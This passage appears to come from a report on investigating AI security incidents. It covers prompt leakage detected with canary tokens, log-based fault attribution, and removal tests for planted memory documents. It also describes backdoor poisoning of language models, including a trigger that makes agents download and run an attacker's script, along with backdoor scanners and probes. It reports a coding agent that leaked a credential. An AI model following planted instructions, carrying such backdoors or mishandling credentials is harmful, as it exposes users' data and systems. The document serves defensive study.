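In the second kind of leak, sellers on the marketplace read what customers sent without having to break in. They attracted traffic by offering models at the lowest prices, then turned on request logging. The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One in France took passwords from two prompts and typed the login attempts by hand, then tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer.

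Customers of these resellers suffered much the same harm as customers of the breached providers, but an investigator who searched a reseller's computers for an intruder would find none, because the owner was the thief. To identify a reseller, the investigator has to know which companies handled the prompt. Dragos traced about 2,000 paths and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify. It also found a seller who added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so a customer's model may receive text the customer never wrote.

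In the third kind, a provider's own systems opened the planted links. Between July and October, a program run by a Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. It fetched them even from about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked as not to be collected or kept. The same program also opened links in prompts that Dragos sent to US companies hosting the lab's models, so those prompts, or at least their links, were reaching the lab.

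Opening a link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than using a key, because software may open links to check them for malware or to fetch a page that the user asked about. One large US provider kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. The provider must have stored the link, but a search company might routinely do that with any web address.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave a similar explanation on 24 November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked for Zero Data Retention. The system recorded the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them, the company said. MiniMax said it had turned the system off on the routes it had confirmed and found no sign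 that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

MiniMax was responding to OpenRouter, and Dragos has not said that MiniMax is the lab in its study. The admission is good evidence that MiniMax opened customers' links, because it contradicts what customers with the privacy setting expected. The claim that it did so for security is harder to check. MiniMax has also deleted the links from its logs, which protects customers but removes a record an outside investigator could have used.

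Security scanning can't explain everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy. That copy could have come from a log containing only links, so the post doesn't prove that they were reading the full prompt, as The Hacker News concludes. They may have been staff investigating Dragos's findings. The episode shows that the provider, or someone it shared data with, kept the link for more than three weeks, but it doesn't show why they kept it.

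### What the providers had missed

None of the three breached providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them, even though they had their own servers and logs and the researchers had only black-box access to their services. Copying a prompt doesn't change the model's answer, so neither the provider nor its customers would have noticed anything wrong with the service. Dragos saw the theft because it controlled the accounts the stolen keys pointed to and could see when the thief used them.

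The models' opacity made no difference to the attackers or to Dragos. In the late October breach, the model never received some of the stolen requests. Inspecting its weights would have revealed nothing wrong, although the system around it leaked every prompt Dragos sent during those windows.

Dragos has a commercial interest in alarming findings, and it alone holds much of the evidence. But companies that had reason to dispute the findings have acted on them. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for a particular model). OpenRouter said the research showed no breach of its own systems and that it was adapting the researchers' method for regular use.

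Some of the 125 endpoints lost their status only as a precaution, so these numbers are not a count of compromises. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named its three providers, and *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) points out that they may not be the same three.

OpenRouter's announcement links to a notice from the provider Together AI that illustrates a limit of canary tokens. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July for testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to the samples, and an outsider downloaded them. The samples included five canary tokens, fake credentials planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider tested secrets found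 in the samples.

The researchers could have learned from the use of a fake credential that someone had read a prompt sent to Together AI, but they needed the company's explanation to learn that it had kept samples and that a coding agent had made a mistake. The incident was partly an agent's error and partly an attack, and it did not require hacking a model.

### What the study leaves open

Three is a minimum, because Dragos could detect a theft only if the thief used a planted secret. Someone who wanted customers' business plans, or text for training another model, might copy every prompt and never try a password. A careful thief might also suspect that the secrets were planted and avoid them. So the absence of an alert doesn't show that a provider is safe.

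The three breaches also can't be converted into a rate of compromise. Dividing a couple of hundred stolen keys by two million prompts gives 0.01%, but this isn't the chance that a given customer's prompt was stolen, because the thefts were concentrated in a few providers and periods. During the late October windows, the thief took everything Dragos sent to one provider, while on other routes the risk may have been close to zero. Estimating the share of compromised providers would require knowing how many Dragos tested and how closely it tested each.

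The volume of prompts mattered because thefts can be brief. Suppose an attacker copies a provider's traffic for six hours in a 30-day month. A tester who sends 30 prompts at random times has only a 22% chance of sending one during those six hours. With 1,000 prompts, the chance is above 99.9%. A small test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no theft occurred, even if the attacker tries every key he finds.

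Dragos says that real customers' prompts passed through the same systems and that the thieves almost certainly copied those too. The inference is reasonable, since an attacker copying all of Dragos's traffic at the point of entry would have had no easy way to leave out everyone else's. But it doesn't show that any particular customer lost data. To find out, a customer would have to compare the dates and route of its own requests with those of the breach, and the provider may be the only one with the records to do that.

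The study measured prompt leaks, not attempts to control what a model does, so its results don't show how often hidden instructions succeed. A provider could keep every prompt confidential while its model still followed instructions in a stranger's email.

Dragos advises developers to plant canary credentials, which are fake logins, in their own prompts and treat any use of them as an incident. The accounting firm could put one fake password in the mailbox its assistant reads, another in the client folder and a third in the assistant's memory. If someone used the password from the folder, the firm would know that the folder's contents had leaked, though perhaps through an employee's laptop rather than the assistant. The firm has to plant the passwords before a leak. To investigate a file that has already leaked, it has to rely on whatever records its systems kept.

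## Reconstructing an incident from logs, replays and removal tests

An investigator who arrives after the harm has to save the records before they disappear, work out what the AI system received and did, and test which input caused the harm. Investigators have long-standing procedures for disks and computer memory, but nothing as mature for AI systems. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a procedure and apply it to their invented case of the financial adviser. They call it a first scaffold and have not evaluated it on a body of real investigations.

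### What each party can collect

The firm in this case runs its assistant on another company's model. The assistant has system instructions, a searchable document store, a history of customer conversations and a transaction tool with policy checks that should block improper transactions. It steers clients towards the fraudulent product for several weeks, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weakness in the transaction tool's controls.

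| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, training settings and the fine-tuning data (extra examples that adapt a model to a task) | Poisoned fine-tuning examples caused the steering. | High |
| Firm | Logs, prompts, customer conversations, the document store, and records of tool calls and policy checks | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured. | Medium |
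| Regulator | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The assistant behaves harmfully in a systematic way, but the cause could be in the model or its inputs. | Low |

The provider's high confidence deserves some doubt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves note that methods for tracing a large model's behaviour to particular training examples are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has an interest in the result. Here it blames its own data, but another provider might blame the customer's documents, and the customer couldn't check that without the weights.

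If the document alone does not reproduce the steering, the firm can conclude only that it was not a sufficient cause. The document may still have contributed alongside the poisoned training. To find out, the firm would have to remove the document from the full system and see whether the steering weakens.

To preserve the evidence they hold, the firm and the provider record everyone who handles the copies and compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that a copy of the document store has not changed since the firm made it, but not that the store was the same several weeks earlier, when the steering began.

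The regulator can save only transcripts and the version name the service reports, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an output to the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it. Without one, a regulator who tests the current model has to assume it is the same one that caused the harm.

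### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt that rule to AI systems and rank nine kinds of evidence, from the most fleeting to the most stable:

| | Evidence | What decides whether an investigator can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state of the AI chips during a response | Later computation may overwrite it, so someone usually has to set up recording beforehand. |
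| 2 | The full context the model received | It usually disappears with the request unless the system logged it. |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Someone has to be capturing them at the time. |
| 4 | The working memory of the host computer | Investigators can copy it in principle, but tools for interpreting it are immature. |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Logging has to be on. |
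| 6 | The document store | It survives but changes as people add and remove documents. |
| 7 | Records of the agent's actions, and its memory | The software has to keep them. |
| 8 | Weights | They are stable, but usually only the provider has them. |
| 9 | Training data and its history | They are the most stable, but usually only the original developer has them. |

The longest-lasting evidence is therefore often held by someone other than the victim. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that would best explain an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to obtain, and they advise outsiders to ask the provider for records early.

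That conclusion fits their scenario, where the cause is in the training data. It fits an indirect injection less well, because the best evidence there is the context that contained the hostile text. The accounting firm could keep that evidence without seeing the weights, if it had turned on full logging before the incident.

### What one agent left on disk

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what an investigator can recover from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and uses a language model to choose its actions. The researchers installed it on a virtual machine, saved a copy of the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

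The session transcript was the richest record. It held the user's messages, the agent's replies, every tool call with its result, and whatever reasoning the model's provider returned. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and leaves it on the disk. Gruber and Hilgert also recovered the agent's dated memory files, the history of scheduled tasks, and older versions of the settings.

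At the accounting firm, records like these could confirm or rule out several of the six explanations for the missing file. A message from the partner naming the outside lawyer would point to a legitimate request. If the transcript showed no request to send anything, the firm would look for a scheduled task, a planted instruction or an agent that had gone beyond its job.

The transcript can also mislead investigators. OpenClaw's agent sometimes hands part of a task to a second agent, whose transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user". An investigator who read only that file might conclude that a person ordered the action. The main transcript may also contain reasoning and tool results that the user never saw, so it is not a record of what the user knew.

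OpenClaw keeps separate runtime logs, which investigators can compare with the transcript. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may mean that someone tampered with the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old each time it starts, so an employee who restarts a misbehaving assistant could destroy this evidence.

OpenClaw does not store the full context the model received. Investigators can rebuild part of it from the transcript, which records what the agent read from and wrote to its memory files. The transcript does not record changes a person made directly to those files, so the reconstruction may be wrong without any sign that something is missing.

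Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave identically twice, even when they fixed every variable they controlled. When they asked for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled task or edit a file that it checks periodically. They attribute this variation to the model choosing its words partly at random, the context differing subtly between runs as memory and files change, and outside services responding differently at different times. Settings and folder layouts, which ordinary code produces, stayed the same across runs, while the model's reasoning, tool choices and notes varied.

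An investigator therefore has to measure how often the harm occurs over many replays.

Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of OpenClaw on Linux and examined only the disk. OpenClaw is also a favourable case for investigators because so much of its record stays on the user's machine. With a hosted assistant, the equivalent files may be on the provider's servers.

### Finding the faulty step in a transcript

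A complete transcript may still be hard to interpret. Developers have begun giving transcripts of failed tasks to a language model and asking it where the run went wrong. A common test of this method is Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs, each labeled with the earliest step whose error caused the failure.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on failure attribution. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short transcripts, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer ones, which average 29. They named the right agent more often, in 57% to 82% of cases across the two sets. The percentages imply that the long set contains only 28 transcripts, so the worst model found the right step in seven of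 them and the best in eleven.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model for this job in *Who Broke the System?* The model found the right step in 38% of short transcripts and the right agent in 69%. They used a different selection of transcripts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for the commercial models.

Their analysis of the errors is more useful to an investigator. The methods they tested often attributed failures to agents that check results or fetch web pages, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. Someone investigating the accounting firm could make the same error by blaming the step that sent the email, when the cause was a note that entered the assistant's memory two months earlier.

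The labels are open to argument. In one run, a team of agents had to estimate earnings from collecting bottles. One agent failed to find the price per bottle on Wikipedia, and a checking agent then used an assumed price. Who&When attributes the failure to the checking agent, but another reader might attribute it to the failed search. Xia and colleagues note that people who label such transcripts often disagree.

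Xia and colleagues also analyzed these ordinary failures with two tools made for tracing planted documents, and both identified the right agent less than 34% of the time. Those tools are designed to detect signs of hostile text, while the fault-finding methods are designed for cases where one of the agents made a mistake. An investigator who uses either kind is therefore already assuming part of what they are trying to find out, which is whether the incident was an attack.

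### The Misattribution Gap

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested fault-finding methods on an attack. They built a team of three agents that retrieves company policies, summarises them and writes a report. The agents share a store of 90 genuine documents, and their reports go back into it. The researchers added a fake policy, written in official language, that led the agents to include customer numbers or patient identifiers in their reports, which the real rules forbid.

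They then applied three log-based methods from the Who&When research to 64 cases in which a planted document had caused this harm.

| How the method reads the log | Its verdict in 64 cases |
|---|---|
| All at once | 32 "memory", 32 "model" |
| By repeatedly halving it to narrow down the fault | 64 "model misalignment" |
| One step at a time | 64 "memory ambiguous" |

Ahad and colleagues call this failure the Misattribution Gap. A company that relied on the second method would retrain a sound model and leave the fake policy in the store, where it would keep causing harm. Ahad and colleagues also count the third method's answers as wrong because they assume a company would respond to them by retraining, but a careful investigator might take "memory ambiguous" as a reason to check the memory.

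The paper reports a p-value of 5 × 10⁻²² for the method that blamed the model every time. This is the chance of being wrong 64 times in a row (0.465⁶⁴) for a method that is right 53.5% of the time, the published accuracy on ordinary failures. The comparison is weak because the ordinary task was to find the agent or step at fault, not to choose between memory and model. The experiment also included no case in which the model was at fault, so a method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100%. The results therefore show that these methods miss this attack, but not how well any method tells the two causes apart.

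The logs contained better evidence than one would expect from the verdicts. The main test model, gpt-oss-20b, writes out its reasoning, and for 59 of 65 planted documents it cited the document there as the authority for including the forbidden data. An agent's account of its own behaviour can be unreliable, but a person could compare the cited document with the company's real policies.

### What the indistinguishability theorem covers

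Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that some auditors can't avoid the mistake. By their theorem, for any sequence of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a truly misaligned agent with a clean memory could produce an identical sequence. They conclude that auditors can't distinguish the two agents by auditing the model, whether they attack it in tests, analyse its internal activity or retrain it.

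The proof compares the poisoned system with one that has harmless filler in place of the planted document and a model that has learned to leak identifiers at the same rate. Both systems therefore produce the same harmful outputs equally often. The proof then relies on the claim that nothing in the log distinguishes the planted document from the filler, because the document looks like a policy and passed every safety filter.

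That last step holds only for an auditor who ignores what the retrieved documents say. The logs in the proof include the retrieved text, and a policy that leads agents to include customer numbers does not read like filler. An auditor could compare the policy with the official rulebook or look up who uploaded it.

The theorem also doesn't rule out tests that run the model without its existing memory. If an auditor gave both models the same request with a clean memory store, only the misaligned one would still leak. This test is a form of model auditing, so the conclusion about model auditing is broader than the proof supports. The proof supports only the narrower claim that harmful outputs and filters that raise no alert can't alone show whether the fault is in the model or in its memory.

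### Removing documents one at a time

Ahad and colleagues had more success with a method that reruns the system. It first confirms that the harm recurs, then removes documents one by one, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the system after each removal. It identifies the first document whose removal stops the harm.

The method was tested on 25 attacks and 14 benign cases. In one attack the harm did not recur, which left nothing to test. The method found the planted document in 21 of the other 24 attacks (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in the benign cases. A forensic tool that judges documents by their content found none of the planted ones.

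In the three misses, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the planted document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that earlier reports had left in the store. Any system that saves its own output has a similar weakness, because a planted instruction can survive in the reports that agents wrote while following it.

The figures come from the sixth run of the experiment. Between runs, the researchers increased the number of repetitions for some models and replaced one of the planted documents. The method traced between 76% and 84% of the 25 attacks across runs, so that result is fairly stable. The false alarm rate is less certain. Two earlier runs had one false alarm each, and zero in 14 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

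The study tested five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the researchers designed the attack themselves, so the results may not carry over to larger commercial models or to other attacks. Ahad and colleagues also write that, according to field data, 31 organisations were caught in the cycle of needless retraining, but the figure they cite is Microsoft's count of companies that tried to plant text in assistants' memories. Their paper has no evidence of how often real investigators make this mistake.

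### A worked removal test

Suppose the accounting firm suspects a document in the folder its assistant searches. The firm sets up a copy of the assistant that can't send real email, restores the saved context and repeats the original request 20 times with the document and 20 times without it. The copy tries to send the client file to the outside address in 17 of the runs with the document and one of the runs without it.

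If the document made no difference, the 18 harmful runs would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40. There are 113,380,261,800 ways to choose 18 runs out of 40. In 22,800 of them, exactly 17 of the chosen runs included the document, and in another 190 all 18 did. The chance that at least 17 of the harmful runs included the document is therefore 22,990 ÷ 113,380,261,800, or about 2 in 10 million, which is called a one-sided exact p-value.

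One run with the document and one without it would have proved little. If the assistant leaked the file half the time regardless of the document, 25% of such pairs would still have a leak only in the run with the document.

The 40 runs are also evidence about the original incident. Harm occurred in 85% of runs with the document and 5% of runs without it, so at most about one in 17 of the harmful outcomes seen with the document would have happened without it. If the replays match the conditions on the day, the chance that the document was necessary for the real leak is at least 94%, though that estimate is uncertain with only 40 runs.

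A firm that did not suspect a particular document and tested all 91 in a store like Ahad and colleagues' would have to allow for 91 chances of a false positive. Multiplying the p-value by 91 gives about 2 in 100,000, which is still strong evidence. Rare harms are a bigger problem. If a document caused a leak in only 5% of runs, the firm would have a 36% chance of seeing no leak in 20 runs, and it would need about 60 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

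The calculation assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the suspect document. Several things can break that assumption:

- Removing a document changes what the search returns. Ahad and colleagues' agents received the three closest matches, so taking one out let a fourth in. Replacing the suspect with a harmless document on the same subject is a cleaner comparison.
- The provider might update the model partway through. Alternating runs with and without the document spreads any such change across both sets.
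- Notes from one run might influence the next, so the firm has to restore the memory each time.
- Hostile text can tell the model to behave differently in a rerun, as attackers did to defeat the MELON defence.

Replays that change one step in the middle of a run are harder to interpret. Xia and colleagues warn that such a change often alters later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, so different replays may suggest different causes. Removing an input before the run starts and counting only the final outcome avoids part of this problem.

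Removing one document at a time can also miss a cause. If an attacker planted two documents and either one could trigger the leak alone, removing one would not stop the leak, and the firm might wrongly clear both. A store of 91 documents contains 4,095 pairs, and testing every pair 40 times would take more than 160,000 runs. Ahad and colleagues accept that an attacker could spread an instruction over several documents and suggest testing the most likely combinations first.

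### A cause without a culprit

The removal test shows that the document was a cause of the leak, but not who wrote it or why. An attacker's fake policy, a manager's careless instruction and a genuine policy that had gone out of date could each produce leaks in 17 runs with the document and one without it. To tell which it was, the firm would need to know which account uploaded the document and when, whether anyone approved it, and who controls the outside address.

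The test also doesn't show that the document was the only cause. Removing the assistant's permission to email outsiders would also stop the leak, and a different model might have ignored the document more often. In Ahad and colleagues' experiments, planted documents raised the rate of harm by an average of 51 percentage points with Mistral-7B and 69 with gpt-oss-20b. The memory and the model are therefore often both causes. The firm can delete the document first, because that is quick and removes a known cause, and then investigate why its assistant could send a confidential file to a stranger.

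### Legal duties to keep records and report incidents

Replays are only as good as the records that someone decided to keep beforehand. The European Union's AI Act contains duties to keep some of them, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are AI systems for certain uses that the Act lists, and AI in certain regulated products. Dehghantanha and Homayoun pick out five articles that matter to investigators. Article 18 requires technical documentation, and the other four concern logs and incident reports:

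| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must record events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to trace risky situations and reconstruct how it functioned. |
| 19 | The provider must retain the automatic logs. |
| 26 | A deployer (the organisation using the system) that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. |
| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents. If the deployer can't reach the provider, this duty passes to the deployer. |

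Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply yet because they belong to the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

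One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, so companies still had no official European standard for what a high-risk system should log.

The start date for Article 73 is less clear. The article is in a separate chapter on monitoring products after they reach the market, and the Parliament's timeline lists no separate date for it. That suggests it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems are not yet in effect, so it may require little in practice before December 2027.

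The accounting firm's office assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so none of the four articles would require the firm to keep logs. For systems that do qualify, the duties will improve the logs, the fifth kind of evidence in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's order. But the Act does not define any form of model version attestation, so a regulator with complete logs could still be unable to confirm that the model it is testing is the one that caused the harm.

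## Evidence from inside the model and from the model's own account

An investigator who holds a model's weights can check whether anyone has altered them since their release. The developer computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, anyone who obtains the file can recompute the hash and verify the signature. A match is very strong evidence that the file is the one the developer signed, provided nobody has stolen the key. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

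A valid signature doesn't show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. If the training data contained a backdoor, the backdoor is in the signed weights and the hash will match.

The signature also protects only the signed files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates, the files that arrange instructions and messages into a model's context. An attacker can change a template without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it whenever the model runs would stop this attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do that.

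A hash mismatch doesn't prove an attack either. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which changes the hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such transformation requires a new hash and a new signature. If nobody signed the compressed version, an investigator can't tell from the hash alone whether the change was legitimate compression or tampering.

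### Testing which model is answering

The accounting firm rents its model, so it has no file to hash, but it can test statistically whether the service behaves like the model the provider claims to offer. When language models are asked to pick a random number, they choose some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses these patterns to test whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model.

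In their test, the model answers five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each. The method compares the answer counts with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and the method combines the five p-values so that one very revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. They set the test to flag about 5% of honest services by mistake. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct, and each test cost less than five cents. That accuracy figure is an average that weights the honest service and each of the 15 possible substitutes equally, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

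A failed test shows that the service behaves differently from the reference, but not why. A hidden system instruction or changed settings can cause a failure even when the model is genuine. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 unofficial resellers, adds that black-box tests can't establish whether a substitute is a compressed copy, a fine-tuned one or a different version. A dishonest reseller might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

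A reseller can also replace the model on only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this when the claimed model's weights are public. It runs the model locally and measures how unlikely that model would be to produce each of the service's replies. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for a common shift and then counts the replies whose scores still look unusual.

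On 26 apparently honest services, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a substitute supplied a tenth of the replies to 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test never caught it in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. Even when that version supplied a quarter of the replies, the test caught it only 7% of the time. When another company served that version and it supplied a tenth of the replies, the test caught it 69% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence against a substitute that closely resembles the original.

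The accounting firm could use the first method to check whether its provider had changed the model after the leak, but only if it had collected reference answers beforehand. For the four models that Miao and colleagues priced, 5,000 reference answers cost less than a dollar. A match would not rule out a backdoor, since a backdoored model might answer five harmless questions normally.

### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

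Before 2025, researchers generally assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens.

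With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish disrupts its use but doesn't steal anything. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure its effect without further training. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Further training on clean data gradually weakened it. The study therefore left open whether a harmful backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

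*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned text was designed to make the models download and run a script from the attacker's address when they saw a file path containing the word "anthropic". With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters.

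That 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of the earlier study. But the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time with 0.0005% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's total.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, and without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The trigger also makes an investigation harder because it can occur naturally on the victim's computer, so the logs would contain only an innocent request and an ordinary file path. A removal test could identify the path as a cause, and since a file path contains no instructions, that result would suggest that the behaviour came from the weights.

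### Searching for a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, they often print pieces of their training data, including poisoned examples, so the scanner collects 510 outputs and looks for strings that recur.

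The scanner then inserts candidate strings into ordinary prompts and measures three effects. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the context influences the processing of the other parts, so the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

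The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model files and recommends using it alongside other defences.

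Some backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples less strongly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Their detection method trains a second, presumably clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the second model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. Prompts on which the two models still differ are worth investigating.

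One test model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. They then scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how well its top ten captured the relevant groups. The ranking scored 0.74, against about 0.01 for a random order. The score was 0.34 for a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. The method gives an investigator a list of subjects to probe, but the investigator still has to find the behaviour.

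A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when the harmful behaviour is known. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in roughly 800 models, then searched for the triggers using the models' weights and their knowledge of the harmful behaviour. Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, so an input that makes a suspect model misbehave is not in itself evidence of a backdoor.

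A simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. It tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so this shows only that an investigator can recognise a trigger that is already among the candidates. After an incident, the trigger must be somewhere in the context the model received. If the firm saved that context, an investigator may need to test only a few thousand words instead of everything anyone might type.

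Triggers based on meaning are harder to list. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Failing to find a trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. There is also a proof that some backdoors escape every feasible inspection.

### Classifiers that read activations

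An investigator can also train a small classifier, or probe, on a model's activations from examples with and without an attack. The probe learns which internal patterns distinguish the two. Researchers often report its performance as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attack example a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 50%.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 99% at detecting when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Some were trained on general examples that didn't include the backdoor's trigger. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that the best probes scored between 93% and 99% at detecting text planted to corrupt an assistant's memory.

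Probes work less well on models they weren't trained on. In *Hidden in Memory*, one method of transferring probes between models scored 74% to 85%, and another scored 48% to 54%, no better than guessing. A provider could train a probe for its own model and run it on the accounting firm's saved context, but the firm could not do this without the weights.

A probe can also miss a backdoor if it tests for the wrong pattern. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model with a harmless planted trigger that switches its output from English to French. The trigger's signal travelled through the middle layers of the network separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a defence that searched those layers for signs of French would have missed it.

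Even an accurate alarm shows only that the context resembles an attack. *Hidden in Memory* found that vulnerable models gave more attention to planted text when they followed it than when they did not. This is a correlation, so an investigator would still need a removal test to show that the text caused the action.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

A developer can test whether particular documents caused a behaviour by retraining the model without them. Hu and colleagues could make this comparison because they trained every model themselves. The models they trained without the poisoned documents never issued the harmful command, even when a prompt contained the trigger, which is strong evidence that those documents were responsible.

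Few investigators could afford to retrain a large commercial model, and those who could would first need to know which documents to leave out. Cheaper methods of tracing a behaviour to training examples are only approximate. Searching the data for suspicious text may not help, because poisoned documents can look harmless. Some of those in Hu and colleagues' study looked like ordinary technical notes that happened to mention the trigger and the command together. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may also have deleted the poisoned data.

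If Microsoft's scanner extracts a memorised fragment of a poisoned example, a developer who still has the training data can search it for the matching document and find out who supplied it.

### What access was worth to auditors

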